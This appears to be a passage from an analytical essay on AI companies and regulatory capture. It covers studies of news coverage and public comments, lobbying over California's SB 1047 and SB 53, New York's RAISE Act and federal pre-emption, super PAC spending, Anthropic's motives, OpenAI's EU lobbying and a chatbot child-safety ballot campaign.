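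Birhane and colleagues found 249 instances of the mechanisms in 89 of the 100 articles. The 11 articles without any were all from Reuters. The results depended heavily on how the team chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, and the figures for officials moving between government and industry were 24% and 5%. The Reuters figures are the better guide to ordinary news coverage, though the team selected those articles for their relevance to regulation. Reporters also can't cover private meetings they don't know about.

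Two members of the team coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44 and agreed on none for 35. They discussed their differences and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. Some disagreement is natural with 27 mechanisms to choose from, but other researchers could easily get a total quite different from 249.

Coders could interpret the labels broadly. In one disputed case, an article reported that Mistral, a French AI company, had formed a partnership with a German defence start-up and hoped to build closer ties with the German government. One coder classed this as economic coercion of a government. The team then narrowed the definition to explicit threats and removed the label from the article.

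A more basic problem is that the list includes behaviour regardless of its result. Lobbying counts even if the company wants a stricter law or fails to persuade anyone. So does breaking copyright law, although a company can break a law without influencing the people who wrote it. Few of the 249 instances could be called capture under Wei and colleagues' definition without further evidence about the outcome and whether it harmed the public.

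The study by Birhane and colleagues supports the conclusion that news reports about AI regulation often describe companies and officials doing things that could lead to capture. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure how much capture occurs or connect the mechanisms to regulatory outcomes. Yet they go further than this evidence supports, concluding that their findings show the "breadth and depth of regulatory capture" and that policymakers should treat it as an emergency.

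The researchers were already critics of the industry's power when they began coding. They have funding from the MacArthur Foundation, Luminate and others, and their paper's subtitle refers to "government complicity". This doesn't invalidate their results, but it makes the loose definitions more worrying, because people who already suspected the industry had to decide which behaviour counted as suspicious.

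Of the 100 articles, 49 contained at least one argument that the researchers thought served to justify capture. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15). Appeals to national interest and competitiveness were also common. All 11 types of argument they list favour lighter, later or voluntary rules, or a larger role for AI. None calls for strict rules to prevent a catastrophe, even though the British summit took place months after Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had signed the Statement on AI Risk.

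That absence counts against the idea that warnings of extinction are the industry's main political tool. It isn't decisive, because the coders were looking for the industry's excuses for weak regulation and may not have recorded a request for strict licences as an attempt at capture.

### Who brings evidence to regulators

Companies know more about their models than regulators do, and critics fear that companies overwhelm agencies with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested this concern using public comments, which anyone can submit in writing when a US federal agency proposes a rule or asks for information. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposals and requests about AI, then used a language model to find the sources each comment cited.

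Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. The table gives the estimates, adjusted for comment length. The last column multiplies each ratio by 4.0, the number of sources the statistical model predicts for a typical business comment.

| Who wrote the comment | Sources compared with a business | Sources in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |
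| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |

The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did. About half of business comments cited the company's own material, but businesses were no more likely to do this than other groups. Tran and colleagues write in their discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often, but their figures contradict this. Of the research works that businesses cited, 15.6% were their own, compared with 40.3% for universities. Businesses' citations of their own research did stand out for relying on preprints, which are papers that haven't gone through peer review. Preprints made up 64.1% of these citations, compared with 38.5% for universities.

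These results are evidence against information overload, which only one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees had mentioned. They aren't evidence against information management, because a company that withholds what it knows will also cite few sources. An engineer's first-hand account of how a model behaves may be more useful to a regulator than many citations, but it may also be harder to check.

The business category also includes any company that submitted a comment, so the study can't show how OpenAI or Anthropic compares with a hospital chain or a bank. A company can also write a short, general letter and leave the legal argument to its trade association. Trade associations, which usually represent industry, cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did.

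Public comments may not matter much. Tran and colleagues cite Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Large companies can also testify to Congress, hire lobbyists and speak to the press.

Tran and colleagues see hypocrisy in businesses supplying so little evidence when the industry often calls for "evidence-based" policy. They suggest the phrase may be a way to delay regulation, and Yew and Judge suspect the same of the argument that testing is too new. But a company could cite few papers because it thinks good ones don't exist yet. The stronger complaint is that companies hold much of the missing evidence themselves.

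### Weak rules and barriers to entry

The interviews, the news reports and the submissions to the Trump administration are good evidence that companies often try to get weak or voluntary rules. The three sources have different faults, so the same mistake is unlikely to explain all of them. The evidence that companies succeed is much weaker, because these studies rarely compare what a company asked for with what the law would otherwise have required.

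Another part of the weak-rules claim is that companies get mild rules by talking about safety, and the evidence for this is mixed. Voluntary testing frameworks fit the claim well, since lawmakers can point to them instead of passing a law. But in the news reports and the submissions about China, companies relied more on arguments about innovation, red tape and national security than on safety. People who oppose weak rules therefore have at least as much reason to be suspicious of those arguments as of warnings about extinction.

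These studies provide little support for the entry-barrier claim, but none was well designed to test it. The former congressional staffer's example suggests that both claims could be true of the same rule. A law that only requires what OpenAI already does makes nobody safer from OpenAI's models, but complying with it may still be expensive for a smaller company.

Researchers could run a better test using Tran and colleagues' collection of comments. They could record whether each company asked for stricter or looser rules, whether it already met the requirements it proposed, and whether it wanted an exemption for small developers. They could then compare the largest developers with start-ups.

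## What companies have lobbied and paid for

Most large AI developers opposed the main American safety bills, asked for weaker versions or tried to stop states from passing any. If they had wanted safety rules to shut out competitors, they should have supported the bills. Anthropic is the main exception to this pattern of opposition, and its motives are the hardest to judge.

Letters to lawmakers are the best evidence of what a company lobbied for, because they commit it to a position on the text of a particular bill. Federal lobbying disclosures list how much a company spent and on which subjects, but usually not which side it took. Companies also leave much of the public opposition to bills to trade associations.

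### Who has to comply

California's SB 1047 of 2024 would have required developers of very large models to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. SB 53, which California passed a year later, mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act is similar. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act covers risk transparency, outside audits, and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

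| Measure | Status | Models that count | Developers with the main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed, September 2024 | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs, or a covered model fine-tuned for over $10 million | Any doing business in California |
| SB 53 (California) | Signed, September 2025 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Those with annual revenue over $500 million |
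| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed, December 2025 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Those with annual revenue over $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Introduced, July 2026 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Those training such models |

An operation is one step of arithmetic during training. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. A start-up that builds an app on ChatGPT or adapts a free model for dentists uses far less computation than that. The laws are aimed at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a few others.

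But computing gets cheaper. If the same training run cost $70 million in a few years, SB 1047 would not have covered it, because a new model had to exceed both the computing and cost limits. A limit based on computing power alone would still apply, and would reach smaller developers as costs fell. SB 53's revenue test mostly prevents this, although developers with revenue below $500 million still have lighter duties, such as publishing a report when they release a model that exceeds the computing limit.

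A fixed cost also takes a larger share of revenue from a company just over the threshold. If complying cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a developer with $500 million and 0.01% for one with $50 billion. But a 1% cost is unlikely to keep anyone out of a business in which a single training run can cost over $100 million. Start-ups objected more persuasively that SB 1047 might discourage Meta from releasing the free models they build on.

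### The fight over SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, and the Center for AI Safety, Economic Security California and the youth-founded advocacy group Encode sponsored it. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill, as did Musk, whose company xAI would probably have had to comply. Ng and LeCun opposed it.

Most of the companies the bill targeted resisted it. In an August 2024 letter to Wiener, OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models and warned that the bill could drive companies out of California. Meta argued that it would deter developers from releasing open models. Google and Microsoft asked for substantial changes. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill on behalf of start-ups, but the firm had also invested in frontier developers, including xAI and the French company Mistral.

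OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is some evidence against the claim that AI companies seek regulation as a barrier to entry, a claim that Altman's request for licences 15 months earlier had done much to inspire. A company could consistently want a federal licence and oppose a state audit. But the bill would have bound all of OpenAI's main rivals and fallen hardest on Meta's open models, so a company seeking such a barrier would have had reason to support it.

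In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener made several changes to soften it, such as dropping a planned state agency for frontier models and limiting the state's power to penalise developers before any harm had occurred. Wiener removed the agency on 15 August and replaced a duty of "reasonable assurance" with one of "reasonable care". Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Among the other leading developers, only Musk's came as close to endorsing it.

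Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. One of his reasons was that it covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Ng, by contrast, had complained that safety rules would crush small developers.

### The laws that passed

California's SB 53 has no audit or shutdown requirement and caps fines at $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, shortly before the final vote. In August, OpenAI had written to Governor Newsom asking the state to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. Either option would have let a company meet its state duties through a voluntary commitment. Andreessen Horowitz objected to any state regulation of how companies develop models. After Newsom signed the law, Meta called it a positive step.

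The companies opposed the bills less as the bills came closer to what they already did. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before SB 53 required one. This fits the former congressional staffer's suspicion that large companies want the law to require what they already do. But the only competitors that have to spend money to comply with SB 53's requirement are other companies with revenue above $500 million.

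New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained that its fines could endanger smaller companies, and a sponsor replied that the act didn't apply to them. A company trying to burden small rivals wouldn't normally speak up for them, though Clark may have cited smaller companies because it sounded better than asking for lower fines for Anthropic.

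Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul for changes to the act, and she obtained them before signing it in December. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, and much of the text now follows California's SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke well of the result. The changes are stronger evidence for the weak-rules claim than the interviews and news reports, because the version the legislature passed shows what the law would otherwise have been. Lobbying may not explain all of them, since Hochul also had reason to match California's law while the federal government was threatening to override state laws.

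### One national rulebook

Companies have put more effort into pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state laws, than into changing any one state bill. In 2025 Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a budget bill. The Financial Times reported that June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had urged the Senate to pass the ban. Amodei opposed it in the New York Times, arguing that it was too blunt. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

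Republicans tried again that November to stop states from enforcing AI laws, according to Quinlan (2025), *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Trump's December order against state AI laws also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving certain federal broadband funds. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

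The industry's public case comes largely from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, so companies operating in all 50 states have some reason to complain. Its economic argument is weaker. CCIA estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that it expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

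A company that wants a single federal rulebook might accept a strict one in exchange for freedom from state regulation. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed something like this bargain. Their draft would require frontier developers to hire federally licensed auditors, who would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate and whether it followed its own rules. In return, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called the draft the most serious AI safety bill so far.

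Many safety groups still opposed the draft, including Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI. According to Transformer, pre-emption was by far the most controversial part, partly because it might override state laws on child safety. Other safety advocates thought the audits justified accepting pre-emption. This split is evidence against the idea that safety groups act on the industry's behalf, because those that opposed the draft were resisting what the largest companies had lobbied for.

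Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Its first version would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covers. On 19 November Trahan published a summary in which the bill instead sets a minimum standard and lets stricter state laws stand. Companies' reactions to the change should help show what they want from the bill. A company that wants weak rules loses most of what it hoped to gain, while one that wants to burden its competitors has little reason to mind stricter state laws on top of a federal one.

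### What Washington settled for

In a June 2026 executive order, Trump asked developers to give the government 30 days to review a model before release, but did not require it (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI said it would comply. In the same week it published a policy blueprint that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test the most capable models but would not let it "approve or block deployments". Because licensing requires that power, the blueprint ruled it out, though OpenAI had recommended licensing three years earlier.

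On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI signed an accord with Trump. They promised internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. The White House then set up a "Super Intelligence Force", whose head promised to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

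The accord fits the weak-rules claim. Public alarm was high after AI agents broke into outside systems, and the companies got a voluntary arrangement while binding bills stalled. This doesn't show that the companies stopped the bills, and some signatories, including Amodei, were also asking for a law.

| Measure | For | Against, or seeking a weaker version |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Center for AI Safety, Encode, Musk; Anthropic hesitantly, after changes | OpenAI, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Google, Microsoft |
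| SB 53 | Encode, Anthropic | OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz |
| RAISE Act | Encode; OpenAI and Anthropic after changes | Andreessen Horowitz |
| Ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Google, Meta, Microsoft, Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic, Americans for Responsible Innovation |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Some safety advocates | Americans for Responsible Innovation, Alliance for Secure AI |
| Voluntary accord, September 2026 | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia, SpaceXAI | |

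Google, Meta and Microsoft backed the ban on state AI laws and resisted the strictest bill. OpenAI supported a binding state law only after the governor had softened it. The claim that large developers seek regulation to keep out competitors therefore doesn't describe what most of them have done since 2024. It fits Altman's 2023 testimony much better.

### Lobbying in Washington

Meta spent $26.29 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry. Amazon spent $17.89 million and Alphabet $13.10 million, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026), which credits Bloomberg. These totals also cover lobbying on subjects such as privacy, copyright and taxes. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million in 2025 from work on AI alone.

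The companies that talk most about catastrophe spend less on lobbying than the others. The table shows spending from April to June 2026. Amazon's figure comes from Quartz, and the others come from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

| Company | Federal lobbying, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet | $5.3 million |
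| Amazon | $4.36 million |
| Microsoft | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

Anthropic and OpenAI are catching up in lobbying spending. Anthropic first spent more than $1 million in a quarter in the summer of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), and it spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. It lobbied on issues including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

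OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that this was 23% more than in the second quarter, which implies that Nvidia spent about $2.9 million in the second. Issue One reports only $1.25 million for Nvidia, which is probably too low, since Quartz's totals also imply more than $2.5 million. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

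Nvidia has won the most through lobbying. In December 2025, after months of effort by Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips made by Nvidia and its rival AMD. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments to China. The government had restricted the chips for national security reasons, so Nvidia was arguing that a danger was smaller than officials thought.

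Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, reports that Meta also tried to add language to a children's online safety bill that would have given the industry immunity from legal claims about child safety and privacy. That fits the weak-rules claim, although Meta didn't use the language of AI safety to seek this immunity.

### The election committees

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the 2026 midterm elections. Super PACs are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. One of them, the Leading the Future network, started in August 2025 with about $100 million and supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan,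 2026). The Brockmans were also among its largest donors.

Public First started a few months later and wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic itself has given $40 million to Public First Action, an associated non-profit, according to the New York Post report *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026).

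Anthropic stipulated that its gift to Public First Action could not go towards elections. The Post also reports that the group gave $3 million to a committee backing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act. The $3 million could have come from other donors. But a gift that pays for a group's other work frees the rest of its money for campaigns, so Anthropic's gift could still indirectly support election spending.

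| Race | Spending | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future over $8.1 million against Bores; Public First about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's committees $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | Marques lost the general election |
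| Colorado 8th District | Public First $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary | Buckhout lost the general election |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in the primary | Ricketts won |

The first two rows come from Stan and the rest from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. The sources differ somewhat on the amounts. White gives $4.1 million for Graham, and Sledge gives a total of $21.3 million for the Bores race, while Stan's figures add up to about $23 million.

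AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, slightly more than Gage's count of $72.3 million. Quartz reported in July that the industry had committed at least $265 million, but it had yet to spend much of that. The $250 million in White's title includes the cryptocurrency industry.

Neither side gained much from its spending. The networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, over 40% of it on Bores, who lost to Micah Lasher, a candidate who had made AI safety part of his own campaign. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, most of it in safe seats. Most of the Republicans either side backed in close races lost, but Democrats won both chambers of Congress that night, so the results are weak evidence of what voters think of AI policy. Some of the money was evidently meant to win goodwill rather than change the result. Transformer reported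 in June that both networks planned to support the same Republican, Kevin Hern of Oklahoma.

Leading the Future spent over $8 million to defeat Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act. This is some evidence against the entry-barrier claim, because if the network's donors had thought that the act would protect OpenAI from smaller rivals, Brockman at least would have had a reason to reward Bores. However, OpenAI said that it doesn't direct Leading the Future, and donations by Brockman, its president, aren't company policy. When asked about the donations, Altman said that OpenAI needed to "fight back" against its competitors, although Leading the Future is older than Public First.

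The filings may also omit a lot. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's analysis, reports that the network passed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Leading the Future, an opponent of the safety campaigns, also paid for some of the alarm that critics accuse those campaigns of manufacturing. Transformer reported that it ran fake Twitter accounts, including one for an invented anti-AI activist who posted violent rhetoric. Its non-profit arm said they were parody accounts run by an outside vendor.

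Some of the money in AI politics supports regulation. Public First outspent its rival in the most expensive AI race of the year, and Anthropic spends more on lobbying than OpenAI. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI's advocacy arm, was therefore wrong to tell POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

### Two readings of Anthropic

Anthropic's critics think it wants rules because it already meets them. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused it in October 2025 of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, told the New York Post, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors."

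Some of Anthropic's record fits the claim that safety campaigns serve commercial interests. SB 53 requires a published safety framework, which Anthropic already had. The company sells mainly to businesses, and banks and hospitals may prefer a supplier with a reputation for caution. It also supports strict limits on exports of advanced chips, which hold back Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, whose free models compete with its own. The size of its donations doesn't prove sincerity, because $40 million is a small amount for a company worth $1.5 trillion. A law that raised the company's value by 0.01% would be worth $150 million to its shareholders.

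The other reading is that Anthropic's leaders believe what they say. The laws it has endorsed exempt small developers from their main duties, and Clark objected to the RAISE Act on behalf of small companies. SB 53 also began work on a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. A company trying to keep newcomers out had reason to oppose the cluster, but Anthropic endorsed the bill that included it. Amodei has also asked for an agency that could block releases, including Anthropic's own. This goes further than existing practice, and no company could comply in advance by publishing a document. OpenAI rejects giving an agency that power in its blueprint.

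There is a weak case that the policies Anthropic supports give it a commercial advantage over start-ups, and a stronger case that they give it one over other large AI companies. A disclosure law costs Anthropic little and costs more for a large rival that has done less testing, which fits the strategy of raising rivals' costs that Salop and Scheffman described. Export controls are the best example because they could prevent whole companies from developing frontier AI. But someone who sincerely feared powerful AI in the hands of an authoritarian government would also want export controls, so Anthropic's support for them doesn't show whether its motive is safety or commercial advantage.

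Some of Anthropic's record also counts against the view that it supports regulation out of conviction. It got SB 1047 softened, and it signed the September accord alongside companies that want no binding law. Both may have been reasonable compromises, but a company that wanted credit for supporting regulation while avoiding the strictest version of it would have done the same.

A rule that burdened Anthropic more than its competitors would be a better test of its motives. Giving the government the power to block a model's release could be such a rule, because the developer with the most capable model would usually face it first. Democrats take over both chambers of Congress in January 2027, when lawmakers will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act. If Anthropic lobbies for a version that includes this power, and keeps doing so when its own model could be the next one blocked, it will be hard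 to argue that it is seeking a commercial advantage.

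## Three cases followed from warning to outcome

The public record in three recent cases is detailed enough to compare what AI companies said about danger with what they asked for and what they got. The cases concern licences for powerful AI, children's use of chatbots, and proposals to slow AI development.

### OpenAI in Washington and Brussels

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that government intervention would be "critical to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful" AI. PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reports that he proposed an American or global agency to license the most powerful systems. The agency could also revoke licences, so it would have had power over OpenAI as well as its rivals.

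Senators from both parties supported a federal AI agency, including the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and the Republican Lindsey Graham, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Associated Press (2023) reported that, like Altman, the witness Gary Marcus, a scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, wanted a regulator, which he compared to the Food and Drug Administration. But Altman was not speaking for the whole industry. IBM's Christina Montgomery, who also testified, asked for rules on particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself, much as Ng did later that year.

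Five weeks later, Time published documents it had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) used them to show that OpenAI had privately asked for lighter rules in Europe. The EU was drafting its AI Act, which puts strict duties such as human oversight and traceability on "high-risk" systems. Earlier drafts had suggested that general-purpose systems, which can do many different tasks, should count as high-risk however they were used.

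Three OpenAI employees raised this worry with Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. An official source told Perrigo that the employees didn't say "what good regulation should look like". In September the company sent officials a more detailed, seven-page white paper, in which it argued that GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, was not high-risk by itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways.

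The white paper also opposed an amendment that would have classified systems as high-risk if their text or images could pass for human work. OpenAI thought it would be enough to label such content and tell people when they were dealing with a machine. In education and employment, it wanted exemptions for tasks such as drafting job descriptions or writing exam questions for a person to check.

OpenAI had a good safety argument for one of its requests, which was to let developers update a system to fix a safety problem without first going through a long official assessment. The other requests would mainly have spared the company work. OpenAI described its own precautions as "industry-leading" and suggested that they should keep its systems out of the high-risk category. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now took this to mean "trust us to self-regulate", because OpenAI boasted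 about its precautions but didn't want the law to require them.

OpenAI told Time that it had sent the white paper at policymakers' request and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

| What OpenAI asked for | What it would have done | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A licensing agency (May 2023) | Let officials refuse or withdraw permission for the most powerful systems | Congress didn't create one |
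| No automatic high-risk label for general-purpose AI (2022) | Spare GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2 the strictest EU duties | The EU agreed, but created separate duties for developers |
| No high-risk label for realistic text and images (2022) | Leave labelling as the main safeguard | Parliament left the amendment out |
| Exemptions for minor tasks in hiring and education (2022) | Let people use AI for drafts without high-risk duties | The EU added a general exemption for minor tasks |

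The Act took effect in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later. Developers have to document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for obeying copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

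OpenAI therefore avoided the high-risk label but was still regulated, and it may have faced binding duties sooner as a result. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. By then, the duties for general-purpose models will have applied for more than two years.

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, who read the white paper for Time, concluded that "they got what they asked for". The timing is consistent with her conclusion, but Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same thing, and some legislators may simply have agreed that a machine-written job advertisement isn't dangerous. The documents show what OpenAI wanted more clearly than they show how much influence it had.

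The two requests are more compatible than Time's headline suggests. Most of the lobbying came before Altman's testimony and concerned systems much weaker than the ones he wanted to license. Someone could honestly think that GPT-3 needed no special label and that a far more capable successor would need a licence. Altman's remarks in London in the same month as his testimony are harder to excuse. He told reporters that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, though he soon withdrew the threat. By then ChatGPT was on sale and the EU's rules were close to passing, whereas no licensing bill was before the Senate.

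The case mainly supports the weak-rules claim. OpenAI cited its voluntary precautions as a reason for lighter duties, and most of the changes it wanted appeared in the law. The licence proposal gives the entry-barrier claim some support, but OpenAI did little to get it enacted and ruled out licensing in its 2026 policy blueprint. In Europe, OpenAI argued against the high-risk label, which would have been a barrier to entry. The label would have brought large fixed costs, which a company with $13 billion from Microsoft could have paid much more easily than a start-up. Dropping it helped OpenAI's smaller competitors too.

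### A child-safety campaign with one sponsor

The most direct example of a company paying for a safety campaign concerns child safety, not extinction. In 2025 Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group, co-sponsored a California bill, AB 1064, to protect children who use AI chatbots. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies opposed it, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in October. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* called it "genuinely sad" that the companies had fought a bill that was in their long-term interest.

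Californians can bypass the legislature by collecting signatures to put a law on the ballot. On 22 October Common Sense Media filed a measure that would have banned minors from using certain chatbots and set damages for harm that chatbots caused, according to Ballotpedia. By December OpenAI had filed its own measure, which the Carnegie Endowment counted as the second on the subject. HSJ Chronicle's *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on initiative to protect kids from chatbots* says OpenAI's proposal "largely reflected existing law". Each measure stipulated that whichever got more votes would win. A parent who voted for OpenAI's version to protect children could therefore have helped defeat the stricter one.

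On 9 January 2026 the two sides dropped their measures and announced a joint one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. A summary by Common Sense Media lists age checks, parental controls, independent audits, and bans on advertising aimed at children and on chatbots that make children emotionally dependent. The state attorney general would enforce the rules.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was fairly open about what the company gained from the partnership. In KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, he said that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that trust was important for the "societal license to be able to operate". OpenAI had reason to want that credibility because several plaintiffs were suing it over claims that ChatGPT had caused delusions or driven people to suicide.

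Other child-safety groups objected to the joint measure. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* describes a letter in which two of them argued that the measure covered only "severe harms" and left out mental and emotional distress. If voters had approved it, the legislature would have needed a two-thirds majority to change it, which would have made the rules harder to strengthen as the technology changed. The privacy group EPIC (2026) added that the measure would limit families' ability to sue.

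In February the campaign put the ballot measure on hold. Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, and Encode welcomed OpenAI's decision not to go through with it. In March, EPIC and others were still urging the company to withdraw it completely. OpenAI turned to the legislature through a new group, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition.

The coalition emailed child-safety organisations around the country, asking them to endorse a list of policies. On 1 April the San Francisco Standard reported that several of them hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* summarises the finding that the emails and the coalition's website didn't mention OpenAI, although the company was paying for the whole operation. One non-profit leader described "a very grimy feeling" and called the emails "pretty misleading", but wouldn't call them lies.

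At least two organisations withdrew their support when they learned of OpenAI's funding, Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding Their Work*. Josh Golin, who runs Fairplay, had declined to join after discovering the connection because he didn't want OpenAI to "write their own rules for how they interact with children".

OpenAI's support for the ballot measure was public. It had announced the partnership in January, and the Wall Street Journal had reported that it pledged $10 million, more than three times the roughly $3 million that Wilkins says it spent on lobbying in 2025. The complaint was that the coalition hadn't told the groups it was recruiting about OpenAI's support. Some press coverage added to the confusion. A notice from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, citing NBC Bay Area, describes OpenAI as "joining forces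 with" the coalition, as though the coalition were an independent group.

In a letter to Newsom on 28 August, OpenAI (2026) backed a new bill, SB 1119, and presented this as a continuation of its long-standing work on youth safety, including its leadership on the ballot measure. The letter doesn't mention the coalition or include a response to the groups that felt misled.

Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law sets time limits for minors, requires chatbot operators to alert parents to signs of self-harm, and could make companies liable if they fail to act. The law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT.

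| Proposal | Main contents | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1064 | Stronger protection for children using chatbots | Vetoed, October 2025 |
| Common Sense Media's measure | Ban on some chatbots for minors, damages for harm | Dropped, January 2026 |
| OpenAI's measure | Mostly existing law | Dropped, January 2026 |
| Joint measure | Age checks, audits, parental controls; "severe harms" only | On hold, February 2026 |
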